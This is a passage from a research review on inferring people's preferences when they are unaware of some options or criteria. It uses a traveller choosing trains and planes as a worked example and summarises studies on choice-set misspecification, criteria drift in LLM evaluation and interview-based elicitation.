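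Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much existing training already works this way. People comparing two chatbot answers usually judge how well each one follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, and may not be reporting what they would want for themselves. The researchers also accept that a single reward can be adequate in a narrow setting such as travel planning, where people often know how to weigh their values.

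Knowing someone's reasons would help an assistant predict how their preferences will change when they discover a new distinction. If the traveller prefers trains because she likes to arrive rested, an assistant that knows this can guess that she will mind noise before she mentions it. An assistant that has only her ranking of trains and planes has much less basis for that guess.

Standards and values can be as coarse as preferences. Whoever wrote the rule that an assistant should book a comfortable trip may have been thinking of legroom and never considered noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain "helpful" as furthering the goals of the person being helped, and those goals may also rest on a coarse description. Whether an assistant is aimed at preferences, values or norms, that target has to still work when the person learns a new distinction. The ideal of a good assistant has one advantage,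 because it can include instructions for what to do when the person notices something new. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, the assistant would still have to learn the preferences of each person it helps. A traveller who likes to arrive rested, for example, might sleep well on a noisy train.

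## What goes wrong when choices are read as if the person knew every option

An assistant can reach a firm but false conclusion about how much the traveller would like the night train before she has heard of it. Suppose she knows only of the day train and the plane, but the assistant's timetable also includes the night train. The assistant considers two hypotheses about her rewards, which agree about the two options she knows. The night train is her favourite under hypothesis 1 and her least favourite under hypothesis 2. The last two columns of the table give the results of the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

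| | Reward of day train | Reward of plane | Reward of night train | Chance of booking the plane from all three | Chance of booking the plane from the two she knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

She books the plane. An assistant that assumes she considered all three options calculates that this booking is *e* (about 2.72) times as likely under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 1, because under hypothesis 1 she would have passed over her favourite. If it began with even odds, after five such bookings it puts the odds at *e*⁵, or about 148 to 1, against her liking the night train best. But she was choosing only between the other two options, and both hypotheses then give the plane a probability of 0.73. Her bookings are therefore no evidence about the night train, and the odds should still be even.

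More data makes the error worse. A day-train booking adds as much to it as a plane booking, because the day train also has the same value under both hypotheses. Assuming better judgement on her part, meaning a higher β, also increases the error. At β = 2, each booking multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by *e*², and five bookings bring them to about 22,000 to 1.

The error also persists after she learns of the night train. Her first booking of it is *e*² times likelier under hypothesis 1, which lowers the odds against that hypothesis only from 148:1 to about 20:1. With β back at 1, she has to book the night train three times in total before the assistant favours hypothesis 1. If the assistant chooses which trips to show her, it may leave out a train it infers she dislikes, and she may never make the bookings that would correct the error.

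The problem mostly disappears if the assistant allows for the possibility that she does not know about the night train. If its initial credence in this is 0.5, the odds against hypothesis 1 after five plane bookings are only 1.6 to 1. Even with an initial credence of 0.1, they are about 6 to 1. Someone who knows about the night train and likes it best is very unlikely to book the plane five times, so under hypothesis 1 the assistant concludes that she probably does not know about it.

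### How much harm the wrong list does

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* simulates a person who picks the best path she can think of through a small grid containing lava. A robot infers her reward while assuming she chose from a different list of paths. The paper measures the effect of this error as regret, the true reward the robot loses by assuming the wrong list instead of the right one.

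When the robot's list contained all of the person's paths and some others, the result depended on whether the person's list included the best path. If it did, the mistake helped slightly on average, with a mean regret of −0.04. If it didn't, mean regret was 0.23. Similarly, an assistant that assumes the traveller has rejected the night train will be right about her preference by luck if she would have disliked it.

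Regret was much higher, at 2.06 on average and almost 25 at worst, when the best path was only on the robot's list and the person also had paths that the robot lacked. Her choice could then be the worst path on the robot's list. In one example, a person trying to avoid lava seemed to the robot to be seeking it out. Still, the median regret was zero in every case, because the robot's wrong beliefs often led it to the same plan as correct ones would have.

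The paper suggests that designers should err towards giving the robot a long list of options, which makes the worst case less likely. That is reasonable when nobody knows which options a person has in mind, but a long list also makes an assistant conclude that the traveller turned down the night train. The assistant would do better to keep the long list and separately estimate which options she knew about.

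### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt at this kind of estimate. Its program uses Bayesian updating to infer from the same behaviour how much a person likes each option, what she believes about the world and how easily she gives in to temptation.

"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" uses a map with two donut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. A person walks past the turning to the nearer donut shop and ends up at the farther one. She may prefer that branch, or not know that the nearer one is open. She may also have set out for the café and given in when she passed the donut shop. A program that assumes full knowledge and steady willpower has to treat the detour as either a preference for the farther shop or a random error.

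Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information rated temptation highest among several explanations. In another, 71 people who had no such assurance wrote their own explanations. The program's three most likely kinds of explanation matched these judges', and false beliefs and preferences ranked above temptation. Finally, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The program gave this a probability of 59%.

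The last comparison is weaker than it looks. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split, and the share of people who believe something is not the same as a probability. More generally, agreement with human judges shows that the program's inferences resemble people's, but people may be wrong about a stranger's preferences. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

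Their "ignorant" person also differs from someone who is unaware. She counts as not knowing that a shop is open when her credence that it is open is below 0.15, so she still has the shop in mind. When interpreting old bookings, an assistant could treat a traveller who has never thought of the night train as if she were certain that it does not run. But this fails when her friend mentions the train, because conditionalisation cannot raise a credence of zero.

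### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that a person's uncertainty can make her preferences easier to infer. They study inverse decision theory, a method for inferring from someone's decisions how bad she thinks different mistakes are.

In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The doctor minimizes expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. If the probability is 0.3, a doctor with *c* = 0.2 treats the patient and a doctor with *c* = 0.4 does not.

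A learner that knows these probabilities can find *c* by looking for the point where the doctor's decisions switch. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But if every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their value of *c*, so the learner could not determine *c* however many decisions it observed.

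This doctor has both possibilities in mind, so she is uncertain but not unaware. Laidlaw and Russell's results on doctors who ignore some of the evidence are closer to unawareness. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner is given this information, it can recalculate each probability from those two measurements and apply the same formula. Otherwise, it has to infer which measurements she uses along with *c*, and halving the error then takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. This inference also requires a technical assumption about how the possible sets of measurements relate to one another, and Laidlaw and Russell give a case in which *c* cannot be found without it.

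A traveller who has not thought of noise is like a doctor who never looks at the heart trace. The method could account for this if the learner's own list of features included noise. But it assumes the person uses the same features throughout, so it would not fit a traveller who began to consider noise halfway through the year.

### A person who is still learning

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) drop the assumption that people behave the same way throughout. In their simplest example, one action usually yields an apple and the other a banana. Suppose the outcome is instead random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste in fruit. A beginner who gets an apple and then repeats the action probably likes apples. The change in the beginner's behaviour provides evidence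 about her preferences that an expert's choices would not.

The observer can benefit from this only if it knows that she is learning. In an experiment without human participants, Giles and Chan simulated a beginner in a small grid with 25 possible rewards, each with a starting probability of 4%. After watching 181 attempts, an observer that assumed the beginner was an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. Observers that knew she was learning, but had some details of the learning process wrong, mostly did much better.

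*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can and cannot infer from the choices of a person who is still learning what she likes. She repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and finds out how rewarding each one is after taking it. The observer, called the predictor, sees her actions but not her rewards, and estimates the reward of each action after every step. In one example, the predictor is a film recommender whose user tries several genres before realising that she likes thrillers best.

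They consider two assumptions about how well the person learns. A no-regret person loses little in the long run compared with someone who took the best action every time:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\, r(b) - r(a_t) \,\bigr] \le f(T)$$

Here *r* is the true reward, *b* is the best action, *a*ₜ is her action at step *t*, and *f*(*T*) grows more slowly than the number of steps *T*. For example, if *f*(*T*) is the square root of *T*, she loses at most 10 points over 100 choices and at most 100 points over 10,000, so her average loss per choice shrinks.

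The other assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann model using her own estimates of the rewards, which get closer to the truth over time. The sum of her largest error at each step must also grow more slowly than *T*. She still sometimes chooses inferior actions after she has learned the true rewards.

| What the predictor has to get right | No-regret person | Person converging to Boltzmann choice |
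|---|---|---|
| An action about as good as the best | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often she will eventually choose each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed, once she has tried them all |

For a no-regret person, the predictor can assume that her last action was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 + *f*(*T*), hardly more than her own. When the best action depends on the situation, the predictor assumes that her last action in each situation was the best one there, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus *f*(*T*).

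The impossibility results rest on an example of a person who takes the same action every time. She may like that action and get nothing from the others, or she may like them all equally. She has no regret either way, so the predictor cannot tell the two cases apart. Whatever it predicts, it will be wrong by a fixed amount at every step in at least one of them, so its total error there grows in proportion to *T*.

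A Boltzmann person reveals more because she takes every action some of the time. The predictor calculates the share of the time she has chosen each action, takes the logarithm and divides by β, which gives the rewards up to a constant. If her total error grows like the square root of *T*, the predictor's grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker when she takes some action very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for several situations, with less weight on those she seldom meets.

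They leave the other two Boltzmann cases open, but show that a guarantee about how often she chooses each action would imply one about the best action. The second gap seems smaller than the table suggests. If every estimated reward is within some error of the truth, the action that looks best is worse than the true best by at most twice that error. The guarantee about rewards therefore already limits this loss once she has tried every action.

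### Known options and new ones

The person in this theory learns how good her known options are but does not discover new ones, because the list of actions is fixed from the start. The film fan knows that thrillers exist and finds out that she likes them. The theory does not cover someone who has never heard of film noir.

The impossibility results would still hold if people could also discover options. A fixed list of options is the special case in which nobody discovers any, so a predictor that fails in that case cannot succeed in general.

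The guarantee about the best action still holds in a weaker form. Under hypothesis 1, a traveller who has not heard of the night train loses a point on every trip by taking the plane, so her regret measured against the full timetable keeps growing. An assistant that copies her last booking does about as well as she does, and so about as well as the best option she knows. If she travels monthly and discovers the night train after a year, the assistant also loses 12 points, then switches to the train after she does.

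The guarantee about every reward no longer holds, because it starts only when the person has tried every action, which never happens if she remains unaware of one. Her choices also violate the Boltzmann assumption, which gives every action on the list some chance of being chosen. Even after she discovers a new action, the predictor can rank her options wrongly for a long time. Suppose the traveller makes 12 trips before she hears of the night train, and from then on chooses among all three options with the rewards of hypothesis 1. A predictor that counts all her bookings will, on average, rank the plane above the night train until she has made about 21 more trips. If it counted only the bookings since her discovery, it would usually get the order right within a few trips, but this requires knowing when she made the discovery.

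### Never considered, or considered and rejected

The traveller's bookings may not show whether she knew about the night train. In the Boltzmann model, if she knows about it and gives it a reward of 0, she takes it on about 9% of trips. If she made 50 trips without taking it, the assistant could reasonably conclude that she did not know about it. But if she knows about it and gives it a reward of −5, she takes it less than once in a thousand trips, so her 50 bookings will almost certainly look the same as if she had never heard of it.

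*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) states the problem more generally. A person's choices may be consistent because she knows every option and always takes the best one, or because she notices only the option she takes. In the second case, her choices reveal nothing about what she prefers.

The same difficulty arises with features such as noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls a comparison "hard because close" if the options are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" if the difference between them is large but hard to notice. Either can split people's choices almost evenly. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

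$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see on careful reflection, β is how much attention she gives it, and η is any habit or bias towards one side. If β and Δ are both unknown, a small product could mean a small difference or little attention. If η is unknown too, any set of rewards can fit any set of choice probabilities, however many choices the learner sees.

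Varying attention can even reverse the learned ranking of two options. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Most people choose the better option in every pair, but the difference between B and C is easy to notice, so the log-odds of choosing the better option are five times as large for that pair as for the other two. When the log-odds are small, a standard reward model fitted to these choices puts A about 2.7 units above C and B about 3.3 units above C, ranking B first.

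If uneven attention distorts people's votes, the votes should contain cycles that no single score per model can explain. Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected from chance, and chance alone would rarely produce that much. But Xing notes that combining votes from different people on different prompts can also produce cycles.

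### Telling the two apart

Choices alone can sometimes reveal what a person noticed and preferred, if the options vary. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option a person has not noticed does not affect which others she notices. So if removing an option she did not choose changes her choice, she must have noticed that option and preferred her original choice to it.

In their example, a shopper buys only from a supermarket's first aisle. Of four products, she likes A best, then B, C and D, but the shop keeps B out of the first aisle whenever D is in stock. She never buys B when D is available, so an observer might conclude that she prefers D to B. When everything is in stock, she buys C. When D sells out, B takes its place and she buys B. Her choice changed when D sold out, so she had noticed D and preferred C to it. When C sells out too, A moves to the first aisle and she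 switches to A, so she had noticed C and preferred B to it. She therefore prefers B to D.

This test is less useful for the night train. If the railway withdrew the train and the traveller's bookings changed, that would show she had considered it. But if she kept booking the plane, she may never have heard of the train, or she may have considered it and liked it less.

Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, instead estimate how often people consider each option from how their choices respond to changes in price and other characteristics. If people considered every option, a small rise in the plane's fare would move as many of them to the night train as the same rise in the night train's fare would move to the plane. This symmetry fails when such changes also affect what people notice, and Abaluck and Adams base their estimates on that failure. They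 recovered the probabilities from choices alone in a laboratory test, then applied the method to hotel bookings and American drug insurance. The method would be hard to apply to one traveller's bookings, or to an option so obscure that nobody books it at any price.

An assistant that can talk to the traveller can find out more easily whether she had considered the night train. Before mentioning it, the assistant could ask which ways of travelling she considered. It could then show her the night train and watch what she books next. If she switches to it while the prices, the times and her tastes stay the same, she probably had not considered it earlier.

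Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, followed individual travel cards before, during and after the London Underground strike of February 2014, when 171 of 270 stations closed for at least part of two days. Many commuters had to find another route, and some kept using it after every station had reopened. Their earlier choices did not mean that they had properly considered the new route and rejected it. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorted distances more, which suggests that people had lacked information. Some may have known about the other route without realising how good it was, so the study does not separate unawareness of a route from uncertainty about its quality.

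Showing someone an option also draws her attention to it. In an experiment in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025), participants gave much more weight to a desirable attribute after a message about its value, even when the message plainly repeated what they already knew. A traveller might therefore book the night train after a prompt even if she had considered it before. Her later bookings without a prompt would help to check whether she chose it because the prompt drew her attention to it.

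If she keeps booking the plane after seeing the night train, the assistant may never find out whether she already knew about it. This hardly matters for her next trip, since she is now choosing from all three options, but it affects how the assistant should interpret her old bookings. They are evidence that she likes the night train less than what she booked only if she knew about it at the time.

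## What people do when they find new criteria during elicitation

Asking the traveller to judge trips can make her notice that noise matters to her. If an assistant shows her twenty past trips and asks which were good, she may start with price and punctuality in mind and realise halfway through that most of the bad trips were loud. She then judges the last ten trips by different standards from the first ten. Researchers have mostly observed this among people who judge the output of language models, because that work requires them to state their criteria and then apply them to many examples.

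### Grading and criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way judging examples changes a person's standards. They had built EvalGen, a tool for developers to check a language model's answers automatically. A model suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and another model writes several tests for each one. While she waits, the developer marks sample answers as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that agree best with her marks.

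Nine practitioners who use language models in their work each spent about an hour using EvalGen to check how well a model had picked out the named entities, such as companies, in 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them required the entities to be proper nouns and at first rejected any answer with an exception. After seeing more answers, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. A sixth person, whom Shankar and colleagues do not list with the five, began to reconsider a rule about hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

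Looking at examples first did not always prevent drift. Two participants graded between five and ten answers before choosing any criteria, and one of them was still among the five whose criteria drifted.

Only some of these changes look like awareness growth. Seeing a new kind of bad answer can make a person think of a criterion they had not considered. But loosening a criterion from "all" to "most" requires no new idea, and Shankar and colleagues describe people as adjusting their criteria to fit the model's behaviour. The traveller who stops wanting the night train because the railway has withdrawn it adapts in a similar way. A learner that kept only the looser standard would have no record that the person had once hoped for more.

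Drift can also be invisible in the data. One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. A learner would count those marks as support for the old standard, although the participant no longer believed in it.

The study shows that drift happens, but it is too small to show how often. It had one main task, which the researchers supplied, and no comparison group. EvalGen also suggested the initial criteria for most participants, so some revisions may have corrected the tool's suggestions instead of the participants' own ideas about the task.

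### Growth or reaction?

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated what people want before they see any answers from what they want afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, five people who had consulted a dietitian or nutritionist and five who had received tutoring. Each participant read a chatbot request, such as one for weight-loss advice, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good reply. They then spent about fifteen minutes reading three replies from different language models and adding or refining criteria. Everyone did this for three requests. Five language models also wrote criteria in the same two stages.

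People wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the replies as before, but the topics changed. The table gives the average number of criteria on a few topics.

| Subject of the criteria | Experts, before | Experts, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Nutrition: visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Nutrition: asks follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
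| Mathematics: visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The "after" columns count only criteria that people added or refined at that stage, so the fall in the third row does not mean that dietitians stopped caring about follow-up questions.

The dietitians obviously knew that some writing is easier to understand, but they had not thought to ask for clarity until they saw the replies. One of them had written beforehand that weight-loss advice should not include specific diets such as ketogenic ones or intermittent fasting. The dietitian also excluded the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading a reply that recommended them. A trained dietitian has almost certainly heard of both, so the dietitians had been unaware of these criteria only in Steele and Stefánsson's broad sense.

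Szymanski and colleagues ask how much the later criteria reflect real drift and how much people were just reacting to the replies in front of them. There is some evidence for both. Experts and lay users often added criteria for things a reply lacked, such as a calorie threshold, which they could not have copied from the reply. But they also turned features they happened to see into requirements. For example, after one reply opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required replies to give their verdict right away. The language models' later criteria were mostly of this second kind, which the researchers compare to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on others. The study used models from 2024, so current ones may do better.

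The experiment could not settle the question because everyone in a field saw the same three replies to each request. If people who saw different replies had ended up with similar criteria, that would suggest they were already disposed to want those things. If their criteria had depended on which replies they saw, it would be likely that the replies had created some of the preferences. A group that spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking without seeing any replies would also help, since some criteria may occur to people just because they have more time.

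The researchers recommend collecting experts' criteria before showing them any output, then letting them review the output if time allows. This records what each expert had in mind without prompting. But it does not make the first list more authentic than the second. The dietitians' first lists left out clarity, which their patients would presumably want.

### Starting from comparisons

If people find it hard to list their criteria in advance, a tool could derive them from examples. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool that does this for large sets of texts, such as essays or patient records. A language model compares pairs of records and gives its reasons. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria and gives each record a score, choosing the scores that conflict least with the comparisons. The user then inspects the criteria and can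 add or delete some, move a record to a different score, or explain in words what should change.

Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation each used Attune on one task for 35 to 40 minutes. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. An emergency surgeon sorting simulated casualties added age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more severe in children. A teaching assistant added opening hooks and grammatical errors as criteria after reading essays where these seemed to matter.

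After this first inspection, the experts rarely changed the criteria again. Chopra and colleagues think that people quickly came to trust criteria drawn from the data. But a long and plausible list may also discourage people from looking for anything else, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right without a comparison group that started from a blank page. Some participants felt reassured when a criterion they had added turned out not to apply to any record. This was a weak reason to trust the list, because it showed only that the records lacked that one property.

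Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only properties present in the records, and that its list may be incomplete. In separate tests on three datasets, in all twelve comparisons, Attune matched experts' scores more often than an optimised prompt did. But the experts had fixed their scores in advance, so the tests do not show how well Attune works for someone who is still finding new criteria.

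### Training a chatbot to help people discover what they want

EvalGen and Attune let people revise their criteria, while *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a chatbot to help people find them. In the paper's example, someone asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and feels that the first draft has the wrong tone. The chatbot asks what tone would be better, but the user does not know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that is too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that the essay should be revealing but restrained. Clarifying questions help people who already have an answer in mind, and this user did not have one when the chatbot asked.

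Training a chatbot for such cases requires scoring how much its replies help, but nobody can observe what a real person has yet to discover. Kim and colleagues therefore have a language model play a user with a hidden tree of intents that runs from general to specific. In one tree, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to "a cat" and "indoors". The simulated user starts with only a few general intents and can discover a more specific one only after discovering the one above it.

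Let *I*ₜ be the set of intents the user has discovered by turn *t*, and let *R*(*I*ₜ) be the undiscovered intents directly below them in the tree. After the chatbot's reply *r*ₜ, the set becomes

$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{\, i \in R(I_t) : \varphi(r_t, i) = 1 \,\}$$

where φ is 1 if the reply asks directly about intent *i* or shows the user something that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. The user who wants a pet discovers "a cat" on seeing a poem about a cat. The open question "what type of pet?" has no effect, because the user can state only what is already in *I*ₜ.

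Suggestions that come close to a user's hidden intent can also help the user discover it. If the chatbot suggests a dog and then a rabbit, each may add to a running score. When the score passes a random threshold, the intent moves from undiscovered to emerging, and later from emerging to discovered. While the intent is emerging, the user can only hint at it, for example by asking for a smaller animal.

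Each tree comes from an existing story, article or drawing. A language model lists the requirements that the piece meets, generalizes them in several steps and arranges the results in a tree. In effect, the simulated user wants something very like that piece without knowing it.

The reward for each reply is

$$\text{reward}(r_t) = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\bigl(\lambda \max(0,\, n_t - \tau),\, 1\bigr)$$

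where *n*ₜ is the length of the reply, τ is the length the chatbot can use without penalty, and λ sets how fast the penalty grows. Each newly discovered intent earns one point, and excess length costs at most one. A long reply that reveals two intents therefore earns at least one point, while a short reply that reveals none earns nothing.

Kim and colleagues used this reward to fine-tune two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They then measured the share of hidden intents that simulated users discovered in five turns, excluding intents that every model or no model had revealed. The table compares the most fully trained version of each model with the original, and with the original prompted to help users discover what they want.

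| Model and task | Original | With the instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2% | 37.7% | 42.4% |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1% | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6% | 40.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7% | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.7% |

Training helped in five of the six cases, though even the trained models left about half of these intents undiscovered. The instruction made Llama worse because Llama mainly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated users could not answer. Qwen offered concrete options and did better. But open questions always fail under the simulator's rules, while a real person asked "what type of pet?" might well think of a cat. The simulated user also discovers things only through the chatbot's replies, whereas the traveller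 learned about cancellation from a newspaper and about noise from a bad night in a hotel.

The gain does not seem to depend on the details of the simulation. It stayed between 6% and 9% when Kim and colleagues changed the language model that played the user or some of the rules for discovery. The trained Llama also did best with a simulated user who knew from the start what the document should contain, so learning to explore had not made it worse at ordinary editing.

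The evidence from real users is weaker. Seventy-five people wrote a story, poem or personal essay with the original Qwen, the instructed Qwen or the trained one, and 80%, 72% and 84% respectively rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10. If the three groups were equal in size, that is 20, 18 and 21 people out of 25, a difference of one person between the trained model and the original. People also rated their finished writing higher with the trained model, and some remarked that it had anticipated what they were thinking. But satisfaction does not show that anyone discovered an existing preference, because people can also be happy with a suggestion they had no prior inclination towards.

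### Can a simulated user change its mind?

Kim and colleagues say their simulator assumes that users discover only what they were already disposed to want, so none of their new preferences are constructed. Kim and colleagues accept that real users may form their intents entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over them, but they do not test how often this happens.

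We can't tell from their results whether a chatbot reveals preferences or creates them, because the tree fixes the simulated user's preferences in advance. A simulated user who has "a cat" in the tree will never come to want a parrot, however attractive the chatbot makes parrots sound, but a real user might. If engineers rewarded an assistant for every new wish that real people expressed, it could get the same reward for creating preferences as for revealing them. Researchers could test for this by giving people the same writing task but showing them different drafts first. If those who saw comic drafts ended up wanting jokes, and those who saw sad ones ended up wanting restraint, then the drafts had shaped what they wanted.

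The other assumption is that users never drop an intent once they have discovered it. Kim and colleagues checked this against the 75 real conversations by having a language model flag possible reversals, then reviewing each one by hand. They found genuine reversals in four conversations (5.3%). In one, a user who had asked for free verse later wanted the poem to rhyme.

The true rate could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only what the model had flagged. The sessions also averaged about 15 minutes, which left people little time to reconsider. The EvalGen study suggests that people drop requirements more readily when they judge many examples. Two of its nine participants replaced "all proper nouns" with "mostly proper nouns", a change that the update rule above cannot represent because it only adds to the set. The traveller could similarly relax her request for a quiet carriage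 after finding that she minded not being able to take phone calls.

### How often answers change when the criteria are fixed

People also change their answers without discovering anything. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions always covered the same eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the layout so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs.

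On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the pair involved more trade-offs and when they seemed to weigh more of the eight facts. Keswani and colleagues conclude from such patterns that the changes are not just random noise. This does not quite follow, because random error alone would make people less consistent on close calls. For example, under the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, a person with fixed values picks the better option 95% of the time if it is better by three points, but only 73% of the time if it is better by one.

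Their second measure better separates change from noise. They fitted a model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed about new pairs of patients, beyond chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Noise that was equally strong in every session would lower agreement by the same amount whatever the gap, so the decline suggests that some people's way of choosing changed slightly.

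The researchers then split people at the median on each measure. The 147 people with steady answers and steady models came to rely more on whichever fact they considered most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. A learner should follow the later answers in the first case and perhaps ignore them in the second.

The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures seemed to keep changing how much weight they gave each fact. But the measure of this change sums the squared differences between consecutive sessions, so it can only rise, even when someone's weights fluctuate around the same values. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a learner can rarely tell from choices alone why a person has changed, and also needs to know people's reasons.

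Unsteady people were harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. For a language model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was only 5 points, but the model made more errors in every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the unsteadiest people also got worse as more questions passed since training.

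People in this experiment had all eight facts from the start, so no new criterion could enter, and this makes it a useful baseline for studies of discovery. Suppose an assistant assigns a 5% chance that the traveller has discovered something relevant since it last asked her a question. She would change her answer with probability 0.6 if she had discovered something and 0.15 if she had not. The second figure is within the range for the kidney choices. If her answer changes, the probability that she has discovered something rises only to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.1425), or about 17%. The assistant should therefore ask her why her answer changed before it reinterprets a year of bookings.

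### What an interview adds

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger controlled test of whether questions help people say what they want. They asked 400 people to describe a social media feed they would like, then randomly assigned each person to one of two kinds of second attempt. In one, a language model interviewed them about the feed's purpose, topics and style. In the other, they wrote a second description, with advice to consider much the same things. Each person then compared the feeds from their first and second attempts side by side, without the interviewer's help.

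| Second attempt | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People disliked 22% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 28% in the feeds based on their first descriptions. Written advice made no reliable difference. The interview sometimes made a feed too narrow, and some people who preferred their first feed found the new one repetitive.

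An interview can improve a person's feed by drawing out preferences they already had, so a better feed does not show that they discovered new ones. One participant asked for sports news, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which sports, the participant named three American leagues and a martial arts competition, preferences they surely already had but hadn't mentioned. Other participants were glad that the interview had led them to exclude things like advertising links or a post about a sick dog, which they may not have thought of before.

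*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers about AI tools for creative work, offers a useful way to separate such cases. When a request leaves something open, the person may not mind how the system fills it in. She may have a definite answer that she has not given. Or she may not have formed an answer yet, although she would accept some options and reject others if she saw them. The review classifies tools by what their designs assume about users, so it cannot show how common each case is among people.

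An assistant has the most influence in the third case. Ram and colleagues point out that when a user picks from a system's suggestions, different suggestions would have led her to want something different. She may also come to believe the idea was hers. The interviewer in the feed study suggested sensational claims, clickbait phrasing and political rants as examples in one of its questions about what to avoid. Someone who then said she wanted to avoid clickbait may have recognised a long-standing dislike, or just agreed with a reasonable suggestion. Ram and colleagues found that few tools record which ideas came from the user and which from the system, and that almost none distinguish a tentative wish from a firm one. The feed interviewer did ask people to rate each preference as mild, ordinary or essential.

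The study also provides some evidence that the interview changed people's standards, not just their descriptions. People who were interviewed rated posts from their first feed lower than people in the other group rated theirs. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.36 times as great in the group that was not interviewed. Everyone wrote their first description before the random assignment, so the first feeds should have been equally good on average. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted to see.

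People may also have rated the first feed lower because they rated both feeds in the same sitting and compared it with a better one. Having some people rate only their first feed after the interview would test this. Even if the interview did make people more demanding, we cannot tell whether they discovered their new standards or constructed them, because the researchers did not randomly vary the examples in the questions.

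## Adding a missing feature or option to a learned reward

If a reward model has no feature for noise, nothing the traveller says about noise can change its scores. To add one, the assistant has to detect that no weighting of its known features explains what she does, obtain the missing feature, and refit the reward with that feature included.

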